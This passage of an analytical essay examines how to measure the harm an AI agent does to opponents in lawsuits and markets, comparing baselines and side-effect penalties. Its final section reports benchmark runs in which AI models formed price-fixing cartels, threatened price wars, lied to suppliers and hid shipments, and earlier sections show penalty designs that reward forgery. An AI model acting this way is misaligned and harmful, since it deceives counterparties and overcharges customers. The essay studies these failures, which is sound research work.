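These results differ sharply from those under fair play. The next table gives the averages for an honest agent that wins 75% of the time and a forging agent that wins 90%. For simplicity, each agent's chance of winning is the same for true and false claims.

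| | Loss against fair play | Loss against entitlement, true debt | Loss against entitlement, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 0 | −25 | 75 |
| Forging agent | 15 | −10 | 90 |

The figure of −25 means that debtors pay an average of 25 less than they owe. When the debt is genuine, the forgery brings the average payment closer to the amount owed, but the debtor still loses 15 compared with fair play. An honest agent that presses false claims causes no loss measured against fair play, even though it takes an average of 75 from people who owe nothing.

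The entitlement baseline also corrects the perverse result in the case of the debt collector who sued the wrong person for $10,000. Measured against inaction, the defendant's agent caused the collector a loss of $9,000, and the collector's agent caused the defendant a loss of $1,000. Under the entitlement baseline, the collector had a right to nothing and expects $1,000, so its loss is −$1,000. The defendant had a right to keep $10,000 and expects to keep $9,000, so the collector's agent, which is pressing the baseless claim, is now the only one causing a positive loss, of $1,000.

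Simple subtraction leaves out H2, which sometimes matters. If the principal owes the opponent 100 but has only 30 left, and its agent hands over all 30, then E − V(actual) is 70. The agent did not cause that shortfall, because it could not have paid the opponent more. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about surgery that can bring only temporary relief. The patient remains below the default of good health, but a successful operation has not harmed them.

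When the agent wins a contest over a fixed stake, however, H2 is almost always true, because the agent could have lost on purpose and left the opponent better off. Whether the agent harmed the opponent therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of default.

### Golf clubs and obligations

An obligation can also determine the default action. Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides not to. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, but it seems odd to say that she harmed him. Alice has no obligation to give them, so the default action is to keep them, which she did. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default action is to hand them over, so the same choice to keep them harms him.

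Beckers and colleagues reach similar conclusions using the default utility. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

The two approaches differ when other people's actions also affect the result. Richens and colleagues imagine that Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with $1, so if the default is the $1 he started with, H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm under the default-utility definition. Setting the default higher would make the theft count as harm, but the default would then depend on how much Alice chose to steal.

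The same error can occur in a lawsuit. If an agent wins 100 on a false claim and the opponent's insurer pays, the opponent still has what it was entitled to, so its measured loss is zero. An investigator can avoid this error by measuring the opponent's position before the insurance payment, or by adding the insurer's loss.

Another of their objections is that a default utility can count failing to help as harm. Suppose again that Alice keeps her golf clubs, but this time Eve robs Bob, which she would not have done if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default must be higher than Bob's utility after being robbed. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. By the same reasoning, a bidding agent that discovers a swindler targeting a rival and says nothing would count as harming the rival. The agent's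 silence would not count as harm if the baseline were instead a default action of minding its own business.

Beckers and colleagues criticize using the guidelines as the default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the doctor has plainly harmed the patient, yet the calculated harm is zero because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is about the drug's own effect, so the right default is no treatment. Both papers leave the choice of default to whoever is asking. This is a serious weakness in a contest where one party both sets the default and reports the loss.

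### Judging one's own case

To apply the entitlement baseline, someone has to judge who was in the right. Often nobody is certain. Let q be the chance that the principal's claim is valid. The opponent then has a right to (1 − q)S on average, and since it expects to keep (1 − p)S,

measured loss = (1 − q)S − (1 − p)S = (p − q)S

The opponent's loss is how often the principal wins minus how often it deserves to win. If the agent wins 75% of the time and half of its claims are valid, the loss is 25 percentage points. If the agent estimates that 90% of its claims are valid, the calculated loss becomes −15 points, and its report will show that opponents lost less often than they should have.

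An agent that argues for the principal has reasons to overestimate q. It sees mostly its own side's evidence, its task is to make that evidence convincing, and a penalty on measured loss gives it a further incentive. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute, over a hospital's AI system that overlooks a tumour, in which each side chooses the default that supports its case. The patient's family compares the result with a human doctor's diagnosis. The hospital replies that its system is the best policy overall, and that the comparison should include only results that could have occurred under that policy.

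If the opponent's entitlement, E, is defined as whatever the court awards, it equals the actual result after every verdict. The measured loss is then always zero, even when a forgery decided the case. An independent assessor would need evidence that the court did not have, such as the agent's own records of how it prepared the case.

The fair-play baseline is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether the debt was real, but it does require a judgment about the rules, and even judges disagree about those. In Cornell's main antitrust example, Apple wanted to sell e-books for its new iPad when Amazon had 90% of the market and sold popular titles for $9.99. Apple offered the large publishers contracts that made Amazon's low prices intolerable to them, and five publishers then gained control over their prices on Amazon too. An appeals court held, by two votes to one, that Apple had broken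 the law. The dissenting judge thought that Apple had increased competition by breaking into a market that Amazon dominated. Amazon's loss against fair play is whatever business it lost through the scheme if the majority was right, and zero if the dissenter was right.

### Lawful force and silent rules

Suttle (2022) describes two complaints about a competitor: that it is using unfair means, and that it has received an unfair advantage. The fair-play baseline covers only the first. Suppose an agent supplies 1,000 units of honest effort against the opponent's 25. It wins 1,000/1,025 of the time, or about 98%, and the measured loss is zero because every unit was within the rules. If the baseline were the usual lawyer, the loss would be about 48. Cornell accepts this consequence in markets, saying that a small start-up has no right to compete on an equal footing with Google.

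Foul play also looks nearly harmless when the agent is much stronger than its opponent. If the agent would have a 98% chance of winning by playing fairly, a forgery can add at most 2 percentage points. The measured loss from the same forged contract therefore falls from 15 percentage points to 2 or less as the agent becomes stronger.

The entitlement baseline does better in lawsuits. If the claim is false, the agent with 1,000 units of effort causes an average loss of about 98, even if it behaved lawfully. But nobody has a right to win an auction or keep a customer, so in those contests lawful force produces no measured loss under this baseline either. The baseline also misses some legal costs, because in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. If an agent files one permitted motion after another until the opponent has spent 60, and the opponent then wins,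 the opponent is 60 poorer but has kept everything the law entitles it to, so the baseline measures no loss.

Sometimes the rules don't cover the agent's conduct. During the First World War, the International News Service copied reports from the bulletins and early editions of the Associated Press and sold them to its own newspapers. Nobody owned the news, and repeating it was not an offence. But in 1918 the Supreme Court ruled for the Associated Press, treating news as something like property between competing agencies, though not between an agency and the public. Two of the justices objected to calling it property. The ruling changed the Associated Press's loss relative to fair play from zero, for someone who had taken the rules literally, to all the business it had lost through the copying.

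AI agents will probably find many such gaps, because some conduct that no rule forbids used to take too much effort. Few court rules limit how many letters one party may send the other, since someone used to have to write them. An agent could send 500 a day and keep the opponent's lawyers busy reading them. Under Cornell's test, the fair-play baseline should exclude these letters, because lawsuits exist to settle disputes correctly and 500 letters a day don't serve that purpose. Using the test makes the baseline less definite, though, because two honest assessors may disagree about what a contest is for.

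### What developers ask of their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of a good professional. The rule against deception rules out forged evidence, but what counts as harm depends on the baseline. If the baseline were inaction, Claude could never help anyone win a lawsuit, because the opponent would always have been better off if Claude had done nothing. The reference to professional standards fits the fair-play baseline much better, since good lawyers routinely leave opponents worse off than inaction would.

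OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

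An opponent's defeat is a foreseeable consequence of good advocacy, so the first of these principles has the same ambiguity as Anthropic's rule. Professional norms again support using fair play as the baseline. Attending to the circumstances of those affected could lead an agent to do more than play fair. A tenant who owes the rent and fairly loses an eviction case has a measured loss of zero or less under both baselines in this section, but may have nowhere to live. A landlord's agent that considered this might propose a repayment plan, if the landlord was willing to accept one.

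## When the baseline changes what the agent does

A developer can penalize the agent by subtracting the opponent's loss from its score. With the simplest kind of penalty, the agent behaves the same way under every baseline, even though the baselines give very different losses for the same lawsuit. With the forged contract, the loss ranged from 15 against fair play to 90 against inaction.

### Why the baseline drops out

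Suppose the agent's score is the principal's expected winnings, G, minus λ times the measured loss. The loss counts with its sign, so the agent gets credit if the opponent does better than under the baseline. Then

score = G − λ(V(baseline) − V(actual)) = G + λV(actual) − λV(baseline)

The agent's conduct affects G and V(actual). If it doesn't affect V(baseline), the last term is the same for every option, so subtracting it can't change which option scores highest.

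With a fixed stake S and a winning chance p, the principal expects pS and the opponent expects (1 − p)S, so

score = (1 − λ)pS + λ(S − V(baseline))

The next table gives the scores for a stake of 100 and a λ of 0.5.

| Agent's conduct | Chance of winning | Score against inaction | Score against the usual lawyer | Score against fair play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0 | 25 | 37.5 |
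| Works as hard as the usual lawyer | 50% | 25 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Works as hard as it honestly can | 75% | 37.5 | 62.5 | 75 |
| Does the same and forges a contract | 90% | 45 | 70 | 82.5 |

Forgery scores best in every column, even when the baseline is fair play. Each percentage point adds 0.5 to the agent's score, whether it comes from a good argument or a forged document. The entitlement baseline adds 50 to every score if the debt is real and nothing if it isn't. The agent can't change whether the debt is real, so it presses false claims as hard as real ones. The stepwise baseline also makes no difference, because its signed charges add up to the loss against inaction.

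The agent's behavior depends on λ. When λ is below 1, the penalty scales down the value of winning, and the agent litigates as if the claim were for (1 − λ)S. When λ is 1, winning is worth nothing, so any cost of effort makes the agent stop competing, and when λ is above 1, the agent prefers to lose.

Scaling down the stake can even favour foul play. Suppose further honest research would raise the chance of winning by 8 points and cost 6, while a forged contract would raise it by 15 points and cost 2. Without a penalty, both are worth more than they cost. With λ at 0.5, the research is worth only 4 and the forgery 7.5, so the agent drops the research and keeps the forgery.

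Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) proved a version of this result in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. Their agent starts with an imperfect reward, and at each step there is a fixed chance that its designer reveals the true one. Until then, it has to balance its present reward against its ability to pursue whatever goal it turns out to have. They show that the agent can do this by maximising its expected reward minus a weighted penalty, the shortfall in that ability compared with a baseline policy. Any baseline policy works, because the baseline term subtracted in the proof, given in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The weight λ equals the odds that the designer reveals the true reward at a given step, so a one-in-ten chance gives a λ of 1/9.

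A different baseline doesn't remove the incentive for offsetting, either. In the earlier example of monthly penalties after a verdict, giving up the judgment raised the agent's score from 40 to 95 with inaction as the baseline. With the usual lawyer as the baseline, it would raise the score from 70 to 125, also a gain of 55.

The result fails if the agent can influence the baseline, for example by persuading the principal to put an expensive law firm on standby. It can also fail if the agent controls when the contest ends. Suppose the agent can settle today for 55 or go to trial in a year with a 75% chance of winning, and a year's delay reduces the value of any score by a fifth. With λ at 0.5, the scores are:

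| Baseline | Settle today | Go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 55 − 27.5 = 27.5 | 0.8 × 37.5 = 30 |
| The usual lawyer | 55 − 2.5 = 52.5 | 0.8 × 62.5 = 50 |

The agent goes to trial under the inaction baseline and settles under the usual-lawyer baseline. The usual-lawyer baseline adds 25 to the score of either option, but the 25 is worth more from a settlement today than from a trial in a year.

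### Transfers and waste

Since the baseline usually drops out of a signed penalty, a designer can leave it out from the start. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives an agent its own reward plus the rewards it expects others to receive, each multiplied by a "caring coefficient". If the coefficient is 1 for the principal and λ for the opponent, the score in a lawsuit is pS + λ(1 − p)S. This is the earlier score without the baseline term, so the agent behaves the same way.

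In one of their experiments with such a reward, two agents in a grid world each need the same key to finish a task. The first learns how to act, while the second follows a fixed policy.

| First agent's coefficient for the second | First agent's conduct | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From there to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
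| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it if its coefficient is above 1/90. Letting the other go first lowers the agent's score by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so the agent does this only if it cares more about the other's score than its own.

The stake in a lawsuit is like those 8 points, since one side gains what the other loses, but lawsuits also involve waste. Suppose an agent could send the opponent 500 letters a day, which would raise its chance of winning by 2 points and cost the opponent 60 in lawyers' fees. The principal gains 2 and the opponent loses 62, so any λ above 2/62, or about 0.03, deters the agent. If V includes legal costs, a small signed penalty can stop conduct that harms the opponent far more than it benefits the principal. It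 would not stop a forgery that takes from the opponent exactly what the principal gains.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could also use the coefficient to make an agent harm others. With a negative λ, the agent would send the letters even if they did nothing for its case.

### Counting only losses

The baseline affects the agent's behaviour if the agent gets no credit for leaving the opponent better off. The penalty is then λ times the measured loss when that loss is positive, and zero otherwise.

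Suppose λ is 2. If the baseline is the usual lawyer, the agent gets no penalty until its chance of winning reaches 50%. Each further percentage point brings the principal 1 but adds 2 to the agent's penalty, so the agent stops at 50%. If the baseline is inaction, the penalty applies from the first point, so the agent doesn't compete at all.

| Baseline | Chance of winning at which the agent stops |
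|---|---|
| Inaction | 0% |
| The usual lawyer | 50% |
| Fair play | 75% |
| Entitlement, false claim | 0% |
| Entitlement, true debt | No limit |

Under the fair-play baseline, an agent that is already doing all the honest work it can now has no reason to add a forgery. But the penalty limits only how often the agent wins, so if forging a contract takes less effort than research, the agent can forge one, do less research, and still reach 75%. When the debt is real, the entitlement baseline doesn't restrict the agent, because the opponent has no right to keep any of the money.

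If effort were free, a λ below 1 would never stop the agent from adding effort. When effort costs money, the baseline can change what the agent does even if λ is below 1. Suppose each unit of effort costs a third of a unit of money, the opponent supplies 25 units of effort, and λ is 0.8. With a signed penalty, the agent supplies about 14 units and wins 35% of the time, whatever the baseline. If the penalty counts only losses beyond the usual lawyer's result, the agent supplies 25 units and wins 50% of the time.

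Some side-effect penalties also count only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses one with the stepwise baseline. One version of the reward in *Be Considerate* gives no credit for leaving others better off than in the starting state. In one example, an agent chooses where to leave a doll for other agents to play with. With the ordinary considerate reward, it moves the doll closer to most of them, but with the one-sided version it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of them worse off. In a lawsuit where the opponent starts with the money, the one-sided version would have the same effect as the inaction baseline.

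The choice of baseline mattered in the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues partly because none of their penalties was signed. In their sushi restaurant, an agent penalized for lost options took the dish off the belt before the diner could eat it when the baseline was the starting state, but not when the baseline was inaction. By the argument above, a signed penalty would give the agent credit for saving the dish under either baseline, so the agent would take it in both cases.

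In another of their grid worlds, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change, in either direction, left it alone. In a lawsuit, though, penalising any change from the usual lawyer's result would give the agent an extra reason to press a weak claim that it might otherwise drop.

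Turner calls choosing the baseline and the treatment of gains "more of an art than a science". The choice doesn't always matter. When he removed the absolute value from his own penalty, which compared each action with doing nothing, the agents in two small grid worlds behaved as before.

### Caps on the loss

The baseline also matters when the opponent's loss is capped. Suppose a regulator forbids the agent from causing the opponent an expected loss of more than 30 in a lawsuit over 100. If the loss is measured against inaction, the agent may win at most 30% of the time. If it is measured against the usual lawyer, who would win 50% of the time, the agent may win up to 80%. When the opponent supplies 25 units of effort, the agent may supply about 11 units under the first baseline and 100 under the second. The usual lawyer supplies 25, so with inaction as the baseline, the principal would do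 better with the lawyer than with the agent.

Under the fair-play baseline, a cap of 30 has no effect, because even an agent that forges a contract and wins 90% of the time causes a loss of only 15. To stop forgery, the regulator would need a cap close to zero.

The cap has to apply to the opponent's expected loss, not to the loss from each verdict. If the agent wins at trial, the opponent loses 100 more than if the agent had done nothing, or 50 more than they would lose on average against the usual lawyer. Both losses exceed the cap, so applying it to each verdict would forbid winning at trial under either baseline. The agent could still settle for up to 30 under the inaction baseline or 80 under the usual-lawyer baseline.

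Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties to fixed constraints because a rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid breaking eggs for an omelette, however much someone wanted one. A cap on the opponent's loss has the same drawback in litigation, since it limits an agent with a strong case as much as one with a weak case.

### Harm in individual cases

The loss we have used so far is an average, which can conceal large losses to particular people. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but the second kills some patients who would have recovered without it.

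Their definition of harm distinguishes the two. For each person, they compare the actual utility U with what that person would have had under a default action:

- harm = the average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))
- benefit = the average of max(0, U(actual) − U(default))

With no treatment as the default, the harm is zero for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered. Any change in utility is a gain or a loss, so averaging over everyone gives what they call the harm-benefit trade-off:

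average U(actual) − average U(default) = benefit − harm

When U is the opponent's money, the left-hand side is the negative of the measured loss, so the measured loss equals harm minus benefit.

An earlier example gave two levels of harm for the same loss of 25, measured against the usual lawyer. The last row below adds the highest possible level.

| Which cases the agent wins | Harm | Benefit | Measured loss |
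|---|---|---|---|
| Every case the lawyer would have won, and half the rest | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Cases unrelated to the lawyer's | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Every case the lawyer would have lost, and half the rest | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The harm can't exceed 50, because the opponent would have beaten the lawyer only half the time. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent uncertain about the harm should use the upper limit, which makes it at least as cautious as the designer intended. If the baseline is inaction, the harm is exactly 75, because the opponent would have kept the money every time.

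How the agent's victories overlap with those the usual lawyer would have had can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the lawyer wins half the time and the penalty is λ times the harm measured against the lawyer's results, with λ at 1.5. If the agent's first victories are the ones the lawyer would have had, it stops at 50%, because every further victory harms an opponent who would otherwise have won. If the results are unrelated, each extra percentage point gains the agent 1 and adds a penalty of only 0.75, because half of those opponents would have lost anyway. The agent then competes as hard as it can, but with λ above 2 it would not compete at all.

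The penalty also gives the agent a reason to find out which opponents would have lost to the usual lawyer and to concentrate on them. It may then press people with weak lawyers and leave better-defended opponents alone.

In medicine, a harm penalty can greatly reduce harm while giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied such a penalty to a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with no drug as the baseline. A somewhat lower dose than the most effective one cut the harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. In a lawsuit with inaction as the baseline, the harm to the opponent equals the principal's expected winnings, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount.

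One argument for sticking with averages is that verdicts can depend heavily on chance. Suppose an agent wins half its cases, as the usual lawyer would, but chance makes the two sets of results unrelated. The harm is then 25 and the benefit is 25, even though no opponent could have known in advance that facing the agent would make any difference. Lindner and colleagues discuss a similar problem in chaotic environments, where a small disturbance can change everything that follows. They think it is promising to compare the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions and under the baseline, an idea they trace to Armstrong and Levinstein. For verdicts that depend on luck, this seems more sensible than asking how the same trial would have gone with a different lawyer.

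But averages can't distinguish the two treatments. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that for any score based only on actions and actual outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which maximising the score causes needless harm. They prove this by constructing environments with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm, much like the three rows of the table.

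An overseer can't infer from an agent's behaviour alone how harmful the agent believes its decisions are, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

### Effects that run through other people

A comparison with the default action normally includes other people's reactions. Richens and colleagues also define path-specific harm, which counts harm through only some chains of cause and effect. They leave out a person's reaction by holding that person's conduct fixed, as they did with Eve in the case of the stolen golf clubs.

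Two stories are meant to show why both measures of harm are needed. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve, a better thief, from stealing his only $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, kills him painlessly by shooting him. Alice prevents something worse in both stories, but the theft seems harmful and the shooting arguably does not. A measure that leaves out Eve's reaction fits the first judgment, and one that includes it fits the second.

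In the lawsuit, an opponent that adjusts its effort nets about 23 less against the agent than against the usual lawyer. To exclude the effect of that adjustment, we hold the opponent's effort at 11.6, the amount it spends against the agent, and replace the agent with the usual lawyer. The opponent would then net about 20, compared with 1.8 against the agent, so its loss is only about 18.

Leaving reactions out of the comparison can be useful when someone else repairs the damage. In the earlier case of the insurer that pays for a false claim, the opponent's loss is again counted as 100 if the insurer's payment is held fixed.

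But a penalty that ignored reactions would not deter an agent from writing to the opponent's bank to get the opponent's loans called in. If the bank's conduct is held fixed, the loans are called in whether or not the agent writes, so the letter causes no harm by this measure. A training penalty is safer if it includes other people's reactions, and path-specific harm is better kept for working out afterwards who did what.

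### Ability instead of results

Other penalties measure what someone could achieve instead of what they end up with. One is attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues' stepwise penalty on any change in the agent's own abilities.

Penalising changes in the agent's ability to pursue its other goals is a poor substitute for measuring the opponent's loss. If money helps with those goals, winning $100,000 from an opponent changes the agent's ability just as much as earning $100,000 from a willing customer, and a high penalty weight λ would discourage both. But spreading a false rumour about a rival might ruin the rival while barely changing what the agent can do.

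Turner's tests show that an agent's ability can be only loosely related to harm to others. He gave agents 1,000 random goals partway through an episode. In a grid world where the side effect was pushing a crate into a corner, the penalised agent did better than an unpenalised one on 780 of the goals. Where the side effect was bumping into a person, it did better on only 493. The penalty still made the agent avoid the person. Turner is unsure why the results differed, but it may be because hurting someone else takes away few of the agent's own options.

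Measuring the opponent's ability is more relevant. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* defines a player's POWER as the best result it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if the other players kept to their current strategies. In a game where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only when every player is already making its best response to the others (a Nash equilibrium).

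To apply this to the lawsuit, we ignore legal costs and assume that each side can supply up to 75 units of effort. The fixed total is the stake of 100.

| Principal's effort | Opponent's effort | Principal's POWER | Opponent's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 175 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 75 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the second row, each side could win 75% of the time by raising its own effort to 75. When the principal does so, the opponent's POWER falls to 50, but the principal's own POWER stays at 75 because it could have made that effort all along. A penalty on the agent's own POWER would therefore not reflect the opponent's loss, since an agent's POWER depends only on what the others do.

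POWER has no built-in baseline, so a designer who wants to report a loss of POWER still has to choose one. The opponent loses 25 POWER compared with facing the usual lawyer and 50 compared with inaction. In a signed penalty, this choice again doesn't change what the agent does.

Replacing results with POWER changes how hard the agent competes. Suppose the opponent supplies 25 units of effort and λ is 1. A signed penalty on the opponent's result would leave the agent with no reason to compete. With a signed penalty on the opponent's POWER, the agent does best by supplying about 43 units, which wins 63% of the time. Its first units of effort gain the principal a lot, because the opponent is not trying very hard, and take away much less of what the opponent could achieve if it tried hard.

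## Market competition: rivals, customers and cartels

In a lawsuit over a fixed stake, the money the opponent loses goes to the principal or to lawyers. When two firms compete, much of what one loses goes to customers through lower prices, so a rival's measured loss can be large even when the agent is doing something useful. If the agent illegally fixes prices with the rival, the rival can gain, which makes its measured loss negative.

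### Two firms and their customers

A worked example with invented numbers shows both. Two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If the principal's firm makes q₁ units and the rival makes q₂, the principal earns q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂). Customers' surplus is what the units are worth to buyers minus what buyers pay, which here equals half the square of total output.

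The principal's agent could do any of four things:

- It stays idle. The rival has the market to itself and earns most by selling 60 units at a price of 60.
- It competes in the ordinary way, with both firms choosing their output at once. The best reply to an output of q₂ is (120 − q₂)/2, and the two firms' replies are consistent only when each makes 40 units.
- It forms a cartel. The firms agree to keep total output at 60, the level that earns them most together, and make 30 units each.
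- It commits first to a large output, for instance by signing production contracts it can't cancel. The rival then makes (120 − q₁)/2, so the principal earns q₁(120 − q₁)/2, which is highest when q₁ is 60. The rival makes 30.

| Agent's conduct | Price | Principal earns | Rival earns | Customers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 60 | 0 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Competes in the ordinary way | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
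| Forms a cartel | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Commits first | 30 | 1,800 | 900 | 4,050 | 6,750 |

For the otherwise-achieved baseline, suppose the principal's own managers would have competed in the ordinary way. The rival would then have earned 1,600. The last two columns give the customers' loss, calculated the same way as the rival's.

| Agent's conduct | Rival's loss against inaction | Rival's loss against ordinary managers | Customers' loss against inaction | Customers' loss against ordinary managers |
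|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 0 | −2,000 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Competes in the ordinary way | 2,000 | 0 | −1,400 | 0 |
| Forms a cartel | 1,800 | −200 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Commits first | 2,700 | 700 | −2,250 | −850 |

Ordinary competition costs the rival 2,000 compared with having the market to itself. It loses 20 sales that brought in 60 each, and it gets 20 less for each of the 40 units it still sells. Customers receive 1,200 of the 2,000 through lower prices, and the principal receives the other 800 from buyers who switched. The rival's whole loss is therefore a transfer, a pecuniary externality like the one in the auction. In addition, people who would not have bought at 60 now buy 20 units worth a total of 1,000 to them, paying the principal 800 and gaining 200.

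The cartel reverses these effects. Compared with ordinary competition, customers lose 1,400 and the two firms gain 200 each. The remaining 1,000 is waste, because the firms no longer make 20 units that people wanted and cost nothing to produce. Yet under both baselines, the rival's loss is smaller with the cartel than with competition. It is 1,800 instead of 2,000 measured against inaction, and −200 instead of 0 measured against ordinary managers.

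The cartel still counts as a gain for the rival under the other baselines. Against the but-for world of antitrust law, the rival's loss from the cartel is again −200 if the firms would have chosen output simultaneously, and −900 if the agent would lawfully have committed first. Against an entitlement baseline, the loss is −1,800, because a firm has no right to its customers' business and so its entitlement is zero. Changing the baseline adds the same number to every row, so the cartel always leaves the rival 200 better off than ordinary competition and 900 better off than an agent that commits first.

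A penalty on the rival's loss could lead an agent to join a cartel. The principal earns 1,800 whether the agent colludes or commits first, so without a penalty the agent has no reason to prefer either. With a signed penalty and any λ above zero, it prefers the cartel, which is illegal and leaves customers with less than half the surplus.

The trouble is that the rival in a cartel is no longer an opponent. Once the firms collude, the opponents are the customers.

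### Counting customers as well

The obvious remedy is to multiply the customers' measured loss by some weight w and add it to the rival's. Even a small weight makes the combined loss from the cartel positive. Compared with ordinary competition, the rival gains 200 and customers lose 1,400 under the cartel, so w only has to be above 200/1,400, or about 0.14. The weight must be much larger for the combined loss to be negative when the agent commits first. The rival then loses 700 and customers gain 850, so w has to be above 700/850, or about 0.82.

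Even with equal weights, entering the market counts as harmful under the inaction baseline. The rival loses 2,000 and customers gain 1,400, so the others lose 600 overall. The total still rises by 1,000 because the principal gains 1,600. Someone who thinks a new competitor is generally a good thing therefore has to count the principal's profit too, or use a baseline in which the principal competes anyway.

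Customers' surplus is also harder to estimate than a rival's profit, which appears in its accounts. Customers lose 1,400 to the cartel. Of this, 1,200 is an overcharge of 20 on each of 60 units, and 200 is lost by people who stopped buying. An investigator who knows the competitive price can calculate the overcharge from sales records. The people who stopped buying don't appear in those records, so the investigator has to estimate demand to find the other 200.

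Once the agent counts customers' gains, the weight it gives to others changes how hard it competes. Suppose the agent commits first and its score is the principal's profit plus half of everybody else's gains. It then makes 72 units instead of 60. The principal's profit falls only from 1,800 to 1,728. Customers' surplus rises from 4,050 to 4,608, and the rival's profit falls from 900 to 576. If the agent gives everyone equal weight, it makes 120 units, the price falls to the production cost of zero, and the rival sells nothing. That is the best possible result in the example, but a real rival would probably leave the market, and customers would then depend on the remaining firm to keep its prices low.

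### Vending machines at one location

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has the most detailed public record of how current agents treat their competitors. In its basic test, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score.

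Under the instructions for the basic test, the agent's primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and it will be "judged solely" on that balance at the end of the year. A customer's refund or a supplier's profit therefore counts only as a cost.

In the Arena, Anthropic's Claude models repeatedly turned to price-fixing. According to an Andon Labs thread quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, Claude Opus 4.6 began by recruiting all three of its competitors into a cartel that set prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The model also promised suppliers exclusivity to get better prices while buying from others.

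Its successor, Opus 4.8, was more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception and less price fixing than by earlier models. In one case the model noted that the simulation allowed competitors to message each other, agreed to a rival's proposal and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. On a measure that counts only rivals, the agreement probably helped its other members, but that measure leaves out the customers, who paid about a third more for those drinks.

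The next model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to propose collusion in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. This plan might look harmless if the loss is measured over only a few weeks, since the competitor would be getting goods it wanted.

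Five games are too few to show how often a model colludes, so Andon Labs also ran other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The models also often identified the setting as a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to justify not paying a customer, so they might behave better with real customers.

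Newer models colluded less but lied more. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 had earlier proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. None of the three new models colluded in their four games together, but all three deceived suppliers across the solo and Arena runs. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it made the number up on purpose.

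In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

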